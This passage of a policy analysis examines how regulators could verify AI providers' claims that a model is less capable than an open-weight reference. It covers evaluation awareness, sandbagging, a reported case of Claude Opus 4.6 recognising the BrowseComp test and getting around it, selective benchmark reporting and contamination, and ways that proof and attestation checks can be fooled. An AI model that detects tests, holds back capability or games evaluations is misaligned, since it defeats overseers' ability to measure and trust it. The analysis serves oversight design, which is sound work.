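A model can hold back selectively only if it can tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured this ability in 12 models, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score was how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest.

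Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so they measured whether models can recognise a test, not whether they think about being tested unprompted or act on it. The evidence on whether such thoughts change what models do is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions, and another in which similar changes had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

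*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. An alignment assessment concerns how a model behaves, but the exemptions depend mainly on what it can do. A model that behaves well only when watched is a bigger problem for a similarity claim, which also covers a model's tendencies, than for a security claim.

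A model can also score higher because it recognises a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that it was being tested on BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research, and got around the test. If the reference model did this, the provider's own model would look weaker by comparison.

### Choosing which version to test

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, but submitted a different version to Arena's public leaderboard, customised to appeal to the people who vote there. In a statement quoted on software developer Simon Willison's blog (2025), Arena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised. Arena then changed its policies and added the released version, which ranked below several older models.

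Heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* noted that the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. Meta had labelled its entry "Experimental", and replied that it experiments with many versions. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun later spoke to the Financial Times as he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist. He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks and that the results "were fudged a little bit".

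*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) showed that choosing between versions can distort a ranking even if each result is genuine. Arena let a few favoured companies test several versions privately and publish only the best. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The researchers also submitted several versions of their own and confirmed that picking the best result raised the score even when the models were identical or nearly so.

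Meta and the other companies wanted high scores, so their conduct is not evidence that anyone has cheated to get a low one. But a provider could use the same method to get a low score, by testing several versions and reporting only the lowest result. If it tested ten equally capable versions whose scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the lowest score would be about 4.6 points below the true level on average. The Code makes this easier because it doesn't specify which version the provider must compare.

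The Model Report offers some protection against selective reporting, because it must describe how relevant test scores compare across model versions and test settings. A provider that tested ten versions should therefore not report only the weakest. In Meta's case, outsiders noticed the problem quickly because they could download the public version and see that it differed from the one on the leaderboard. They could not download a closed model to make the same comparison.

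### Leaked questions

The other model's score can also be wrong in the provider's favour. If a model's training data includes a benchmark's questions and answers, the model can recite answers instead of working them out. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that training a model on the questions from six benchmarks raised its average score from 42.5% to 53.3%.

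*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for leaked benchmark questions in four open-weight base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. The researchers gave each model questions from 20 benchmarks and let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, though none of this was in their instructions. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming test, and 35% of GPQA-Main, a set of difficult science questions. The figures for DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base were 9% and 0%.

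The researchers then recalculated each model's average score with every leaked question marked wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

The correction moved ERNIE from first place to last. It is harsh, because a model could probably have solved some of the leaked questions anyway, but it shows how unreliable the original ranking was. A provider whose model performed like DeepSeek's could have claimed that its model was 7 points behind ERNIE, when the corrected scores would put it 8 points ahead.

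The problem also appears in finished models. The same researchers tested two of them on 89 programming tasks and on modified versions of those tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 75.8% on the originals and 62.5% on the modified versions, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 83.8% and 68.0%. The researchers think the models were too closely fitted to the originals, though some of the drop could be because the modified tasks were harder.

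Even an honest provider would have little reason to look for leaks in the open-weight model's training data, because it could lose the exemption if it found any. Leaks in its own training data would instead raise its own model's score and weaken its claim.

### What outsiders can test for themselves

Defenders of the security exemption can answer that anyone can download the open-weight model and retest it. CAISI did this with DeepSeek V4 Pro, using cloud hardware, and found the model weaker than its developer's results suggested. Outsiders can also check for leaked test questions, and they can repeat these tests years later because the downloaded file does not change.

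This is a strong but incomplete answer. If the provider names the open-weight model and the tests, it risks being caught if it exaggerates that model's ability for long. Only the results for the provider's own model stay hidden, but the provider benefits if that model scores low.

Once the provider's model is on the market, customers can partly check its reported score by running the same tests. If one of them gets a clearly higher score, the provider's figure was too low. But another low score would not confirm the provider's claim, because the version on sale usually has refusals and filters, and customers can rarely retrain it as freely as someone who stole the model could.

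The reply does not help much with the similarity exemption. The reference will often be an earlier closed model from the same company, so outsiders cannot examine the weights of either model. Companies also withdraw old models from sale, and after that even paying customers cannot check the reference's score.

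## Ways to check a provider's claim

A claim that one model is less capable or no riskier than another depends on six separate assumptions. If any is false, the model should not get the exemption.

| What has to be true | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| The tested model is the one on the market | The provider tests a weaker version than the one it sells |
| The tests fit the risk | The provider compares mathematics scores when the danger is hacking |
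| The testers drew out the model's full ability | They stop each run early or leave refusals in place |
| The scoring was honest | The provider reports only the lowest of ten results |
| The reference model qualifies | The open-weight model owes its high score to leaked questions |
| The claim still holds today | The provider has since trained its model further |

An official who is 95% sure of each of the six facts can be only about 74% sure that all six are true (0.95⁶), if the doubts are independent. No single check covers all six, so the AI Office would have to combine several.

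### Complete records

The easiest check is to ask the provider for everything another team would need to repeat the comparison. This would include the test code, prompts, tools, token budgets, results on every question and samples of the models' outputs. An official can use this material to see whether the tests fit the risk and whether both models had fair settings.

The Code already calls for much of this, at least for a similarity claim. Signatories must keep detailed descriptions of the evaluations they conduct under the chapter for at least ten years after launch. The evaluations must also be reproducible, and the glossary suggests that a signatory could show this by giving the AI Office its test data, code and elicitation techniques.

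The Model Report's minimum of five random samples per evaluation is too small to reveal most scoring errors. If a software fault causes 5% of the answers to be marked wrongly, there is a 77% chance that five samples will include none of them. The AI Office would need 59 samples for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The AI Office can ask for more samples, but the provider draws them and could keep drawing until it liked the result. To prevent this, the provider could first send the AI Office a digital fingerprint of all its outputs, which would reveal any later change. The AI Office would then pick the samples at random.

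Even a complete file can't show what would have happened under other settings. It may record that each run stopped after 16,000 tokens, but not the score the model would have reached with 10 million.

### Tests and margins fixed in advance

A provider that commits to its tests, settings and margin before it sees any results can't quietly drop the benchmarks that go against it. Some evidence from medicine suggests that this matters. In 2015, Kaplan and Irvin compared large trials of heart disease treatments, all funded by a US government institute. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers registered their trials in advance, only 2 of 25 did, though other things may have changed too.

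Signatories could put such a plan in their safety framework, which they must confirm at least two weeks before a model goes on the market and send to the AI Office within five business days. They must also log every later change. The plan could name the open-weight models to be compared, the tests, the margin and the result that would defeat the company's claim. A company that wanted to keep the plan confidential could file only a fingerprint of it and reveal the plan later. OpenAI told METR that it had set thresholds for gpt-oss in advance, and a fingerprint would have let it prove this afterwards.

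A provider can get around this check by running the tests privately and then writing a plan to suit the results, unless the tests use questions it has never seen.

### Secret tests

A third party can test the models on questions that neither developer has seen, so training on leaked answers can't inflate the open-weight model's score. The third party can run that model on its own computers, which keeps the questions secret for later tests.

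With closed models, test questions are harder to keep secret because they normally pass through the provider's servers. The evaluator has to trust the provider to obey the Code's ban on storing or analysing test runs. A provider that broke the rule could train its next model to fail those questions. The evaluator can retire questions after use, but writing new ones is expensive, particularly for long hacking tasks.

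Keeping a test secret also doesn't ensure that it measures a model's full capability. A model that refuses dangerous requests or runs out of tokens will still score low.

### Repeating the test

The AI Office or an evaluator can repeat part of the provider's test and check whether the model gets a similar score. Suppose a provider reports 40% on 2,000 questions. The AI Office repeats 200 of them, chosen at random, with a larger token budget, and the model scores 52%. The standard error on 200 questions is about 3.5 points, so the 12-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

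The AI Office should not expect an exact match, even from an honest provider. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that the results of ordinary AI calculations vary slightly with the software and with how many requests the computer handles at once. These variations can change a word in the model's output, which can then alter everything after it. The AI Office should therefore compare scores and investigate only differences too large to be due to chance.

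The simplest way to repeat a test is to use the same interface as customers. This is quick and doesn't expose the weights, but the provider controls which model answers the requests. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only during those tests. Researchers had exposed the problem by measuring the cars' emissions on the road. Similarly, the AI Office could buy access through ordinary accounts and compare the scores with those from its official account.

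Testers who have the weights can remove the model's refusals, train it further and run it for as long as they like. They can also check whether the provider's earlier outputs came from those weights. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) makes compact fingerprints of the values a model calculates while producing an answer, which can reveal that someone has altered the model. The method tolerates small numerical differences and adds little computing overhead. However, *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) notes that such methods work only for a checker who has the weights and the full text the model received. The AI Office could meet that condition, unlike an ordinary customer of a closed model.

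### A second team paid to raise the score

The provider benefits if its own model scores low, so the AI Office could hire another team that benefits if the model scores high. The provider would give the team the model and its reported score, and the team would have perhaps 20 business days to raise the score with better prompts, tools or training. If the team raised it above the open-weight model's score, the provider's claim that its model is less capable would fail.

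The provider could meanwhile do its best to raise the open-weight model's score. Each side would then be working on the model it wanted to score higher, so neither score would be low for lack of effort.

A failed attempt to improve the provider's model is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the team may not have been good enough. The AI Office could test the team's ability by also giving it a practice model with a deliberately hidden skill, as UK AISI did in its exercise on sandbagging. If the team missed the hidden skill, its failure to improve the provider's model would be little evidence that the model is less capable.

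Bonuses for higher scores conflict with the rule, proposed in the open letter on embedded evaluators, that payment should not depend on findings. They could also tempt the team to cheat, for example by training the model on the test's answers, so someone outside the team would have to confirm that the higher score reflected real ability.

Samwald and colleagues list bug bounties among the ways to monitor a model after release. A provider could offer a bounty to anyone who could raise its model's score, and would pay only if somebody succeeded.

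### New checks after changes

A claim that is true at launch can become false within a month. The open-weight model will remain available, so the main danger is that the provider's own model becomes more capable through extra training, new tools or more computing time.

The duty to update the Model Report covers part of this problem. If a deliberate change to the model triggers an update, the signatory must finish the update before releasing the change. The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which its case that the risks are acceptable would no longer hold. A provider could list the end of an exemption as one of those conditions.

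A provider could repeat a short comparison whenever it runs the lighter tests that the Code requires throughout a model's life, and order a longer one if its model came within an agreed margin of the open-weight model. This would avoid a full new comparison after every change.

### Attestation

Attestation can prove that the model in the provider's original test is the one customers use. Repeating the test can't prove this, though it shows what a model can do. Attestation combines a fingerprint of the model with evidence, from secure hardware or a mathematical proof, that this model produced a particular result.

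#### Fingerprinting the weights

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single model parameter changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string. A provider can therefore commit to a model's weights without revealing them by sending their string to the AI Office. If the AI Office later obtains the weights, it can recompute the string and check that it matches the one the provider sent.

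For large models, developers often use a Merkle tree. They split the weights into blocks, hash each block, then hash the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, remains. To prove that a block belongs to the model, the provider reveals the block and the neighbouring hashes on its path to the root. Even with a billion blocks, the provider has to reveal only about 30 hashes.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) notes that a developer can commit to released weights once and reuse the commitment in later audits. A fingerprint also makes it easy to see whether a model has changed since its last check, but not whether the change matters, because compressing a model to make it cheaper to run alters the fingerprint as much as training it to hack does. The provider would have to register a separate fingerprint for each version.

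#### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in an isolated, encrypted area called a trusted execution environment, or enclave. Even the owner of the computer can't read or change what happens inside. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used one to test a model for an auditor and a provider who don't trust each other:

1. The enclave starts from publicly available software and creates encryption keys. The hardware signs a statement of which software is running.
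2. The auditor and the provider check the signature. The auditor then sends the encrypted test, and the provider sends the encrypted model.
3. The enclave decrypts both, hashes them and runs the test.
4. It publishes a signed record that ties the hashes to a single overall result.

Customers can later ask for signed replies, which show that the model answering them has the same hash as the tested model. This design also solves the main problem with secret tests, because the provider never sees the questions and the auditor never sees the weights.

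The prototype ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on Amazon's cloud. It produced 1.84 tokens per second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with 202 tokens per second at $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU). At the prototype's speed, generating 1 million tokens, CAISI's budget for one hacking task, would take more than six days. Most of the extra cost came from using general-purpose processors instead of GPUs. Schnabl and colleagues expect secure GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as a factor of five.

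The enclave also had too little memory for the full model, so the researchers compressed it. The compressed model answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to the compression and to a difference in how much text each set-up could handle. In an exemption claim, this error would favour the provider, because the signed record would be genuine but the score in it would be 7.5 points too low.

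Everyone involved must also trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have found ways to attack several kinds of enclave. Running the same test on hardware from different makers would make a false result less likely, but a single broken enclave could then leak the weights.

Some providers may already have the equipment for this method. The Code's security measures include running unreleased models in attested enclaves "as appropriate", and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* gives protecting model weights as a reason to adopt such technology. But a provider that claims the security exemption doesn't have to install it, so the companies whose claims most need checking may be the least equipped.

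#### Zero-knowledge proofs

With a zero-knowledge proof, a provider can show that a model with a given fingerprint produced a given answer, without revealing anything else about the weights. The proof relies on mathematics, so the checker doesn't have to trust a chip maker. Checking the proof takes far less computation than making it.

The provider first rewrites the model's calculations as equations between whole numbers. Most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication, in which every entry of the result is a long sum. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, describe how the "sumcheck" protocol verifies such a sum without adding it up again. Suppose the provider claims that

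Σ g(x₁, …, xₙ) = v

where each x is 0 or 1, so the sum has 2ⁿ terms. The provider sends a short polynomial s₁(X), which should equal the same sum with x₁ replaced by X. The checker confirms that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = v, picks a random number r₁, and asks the provider to prove that the remaining sum equals s₁(r₁). Each round removes one variable, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds. At the end the checker needs only a single value of g, which it can verify against the fingerprints of the data.

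A provider that starts with a false total has to send a false polynomial at some point. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few values, so checking at a random value will almost certainly reveal the false one. Solberg puts the probability of error in Sable, a proof system published in November 2026, at 2⁻¹⁰³.

The table shows that proofs have become much faster. All the entries except the enclave are proof systems. Their speeds are only roughly comparable, because the systems differ in security, hardware and the length of text they handle.

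| Prototype | Model | Hardware | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave of Schnabl and colleagues (2025) | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Cloud processor | 1.84 |
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | One A100 GPU | About 2.6 |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | About 44 |
| Attestable (2026) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | One H100 GPU | 53 |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion | One H100 GPU | About 111 |

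Sable proves a text of 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds for 6.4 cents. At that rate, a test of 200 questions of that length would take about five hours on one GPU and cost $12.80. But Sable doesn't yet hide the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely. Sable is therefore best suited to open-weight models, which outsiders can already test without a proof.

FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, can prove a model's inference without revealing the weights. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. FlashProve is fast on Llama 4 Maverick partly because the model uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec,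 2026) puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times the normal computation. That is too much for everyday use, but an exemption claim needs proofs only for a test and perhaps a few live replies.

Text length is a bigger obstacle. Solberg tested Sable on texts of up to 16,384 tokens, and FlashProve's published speed is for windows of 1,024 tokens. Hacking tests can use millions of tokens per task, so proofs are currently practical for question-and-answer tests but not for many of the tests that matter most for a security claim.

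Checking only a random part of the calculation takes less computing power. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves the calculation only for randomly chosen layers of a model, and reached 70 billion parameters in a single run. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) goes further by revealing a few values from the calculation, along with the weights behind them. Committing to the whole calculation took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof on a model with 7 billion parameters.

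If a share σ of the steps is false and the checker samples k of them, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ

With 50 samples, the chance of finding at least one false step is 99.5% if a tenth of the steps are false, but 39% if one in a hundred is. Sampling is therefore likely to catch a provider that swaps the whole model but can easily miss small changes. Song's system also uses sampling, and it tolerates false computation below a set threshold, which is half by default. A provider could therefore replace almost half of the tokens in every reply without failing the check. A stricter threshold requires more samples and a slower proof.

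#### What a proof leaves open

A valid proof shows which calculation took place, but not whether it was a good test. A provider could prove that its model scored 41% with a small token budget, no tools and all its refusals in place, and the official would still not know what the model could do with a larger budget, tools and fewer refusals.

Sandbagging also passes, because a model that holds back is still running its own weights correctly. Song explicitly excludes cases where a model strategically shortens its reasoning, and doesn't guarantee that the results of outside tools are true. The second gap matters in hacking tests, where a model depends on what the target computer sends back.

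Some systems also let a provider tamper with the answer. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof covers only one token by default, and a truncated reply still passes as a complete, shorter one. A provider that wanted a low score could cut off answers before the model reached the solution. Sable avoids this by proving the whole reply, including the rule for when to stop.

Both systems work with a whole-number version of the model, because ordinary AI arithmetic is too inexact for this kind of proof. The conversion can lower scores. In Solberg's tests, two Qwen3 models lost 1.4 to 1.7 points on general knowledge and school mathematics. If a provider relied on a gap of 2 points, most of that gap would come from the conversion unless the checker converted both models.

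Attestation can still help enforce good elicitation. The signed or proved record can include the prompt, the tools and the token limit, so the provider can't later exaggerate how hard it tried. An expert still has to decide whether those settings were good enough.

### A public register of claims

A register of exemptions could follow the example of the AI Act's database of systems that providers consider not high-risk. Each entry could give the model version, the exemption, the reference or open-weight model, the tests, the date and the fingerprint of the weights. Researchers could then test the open-weight model themselves. Anyone could also see whether a provider had used one exempt model as the reference for another, which would expose a chain of small increases.

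Thieves could use a public list of security exemptions to find models that may have little protection. They would gain little if the providers' claims were true, but a false claim would lead them to a valuable, poorly guarded model. The AI Office could keep the security entries confidential and publish only their number. Publishing similarity claims doesn't carry this risk, because the provider still has to secure the model.

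### Whistleblower channels

An employee may be the only person who can reveal that a team ran a longer test, got a higher score and left that score out. No file or proof would show this if the company never recorded the run.

The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, for instance through the AI Office's channel. However, only a few people may know how a company ran a comparison, which would make them easy to identify. The AI Office can't count on one of them coming forward, so whistleblowing works best as a deterrent to hiding results.

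### Random audits

The AI Office can deter false claims by checking only some of them, as the EU's car rules do. Under a regulation the EU adopted after the Volkswagen scandal, national authorities must test at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered.

The share of exemption claims that the AI Office would have to audit depends on what a provider could gain and lose. Suppose a false claim saves the provider S, an audit catches it with probability d, and the fine is F. If the provider cares only about money and is indifferent to risk, cheating stops paying when the share of claims audited, a, satisfies

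a × d × F ≥ S, or a ≥ S / (d × F)

Suppose a false claim saves a provider €3 million and an audit catches it 60% of the time. If the fine is €15 million, the AI Office must audit 3 / (0.6 × 15), or one claim in three, for the expected fine to equal the saving. If the fine is €300 million, auditing one in sixty is enough.

These are maximum fines. The limit is €15 million for a provider with a global turnover of up to €500 million, and €300 million for one with a turnover of €10 billion. The Commission may impose much less, especially on a company that seems to have made an honest mistake. The table shows how the result changes with smaller fines and less effective audits.

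| Fine | Chance that an audit catches a false claim | Share of claims to audit |
|---|---|---|
| €15 million | 60% | 1 in 3 |
| €300 million | 60% | 1 in 60 |
| €15 million | 20% | Every claim |
| €300 million | 20% | 1 in 20 |
| €30 million | 60% | 1 in 6 |
| €1.5 million | 60% | Even auditing every claim would not be enough |

A 20% chance of detection is plausible, since UK AISI's experts did badly at finding hidden ability. Better audits would therefore be as useful as larger fines. Doubling the chance of detection halves the number of audits the AI Office needs.

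The calculation leaves out some costs to the provider, such as damage to its reputation, so the real threshold may be lower. But very low audit rates may not work in such a small industry. If providers made 20 claims a year, auditing one in sixty would mean one audit every three years, and companies might stop taking the threat of an audit seriously. The AI Office could instead set a minimum of a few audits a year and audit borderline claims more often than clear-cut ones.

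Fines also can't deter honest mistakes, because a provider that believes its model is weaker has no reason to think an audit would find otherwise.

### Cost, secrecy and delay

Records, advance plans and fingerprints cost little and barely delay a launch, because the provider produces most of the material anyway. Repeating a short test takes days. Using a second team is probably the most expensive option, because it takes skilled people weeks. It therefore makes sense only for close claims. For a security claim, the team could do this work after launch.

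Checks range from testing through an interface, which reveals the least about a model, to handing over its weights, which reveals the most. Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs could allow deep checks without handing over the weights, but they need specialised engineering. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (June 2026) still described proof systems for language models as early-stage infrastructure. Requiring a proof for every claim would therefore be premature, though a provider could already volunteer one for a short test.

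Detailed records would burden smaller companies most. The Code lets them give less detail in their Model Reports where their size requires it. Providers could fill in a short standard form when the capability gap is wide and give more evidence when it is narrow, which would be fairer than requiring a full file from everyone.

The Code already permits every voluntary check described here. Under its existing powers, the AI Office can also request records, repeat tests and bring in outside experts to try to raise a model's score. It could issue guidance telling providers which records, margins and fingerprints it expects for a security claim. It could also request documents at random. Its power to test models at random is less certain, because it must first find the documents insufficient or be investigating a systemic risk. A compulsory public register or a general duty to use attestation would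 probably need a revised Code or a new law.

The table rates the evidence each check can provide about the six facts. It leaves out random audits, which are only as good as the checks the auditor uses.

| Check | Same model | Right tests | Full ability | Honest scoring | Valid reference | Still true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete records | None | Good | Some | Some | Some | None |
| Plan fixed in advance | None | Good | Some | Some | Some | None |
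| Secret tests | None | Some | None | Good | Some | None |
| Repeat test through an interface | Some | Good | Some | Good | Some | Good |
| Repeat test on the weights | Some | Good | Some | Good | Some | Some |
| Second team paid to raise the score | None | None | Good | Some | None | None |
| New checks after changes | None | Some | Some | None | Some | Good |
| Attested test | Good | None | None | Good | Some | Some |
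| Public register | None | Some | None | None | Good | Some |
| Whistleblower channels | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some | Some |
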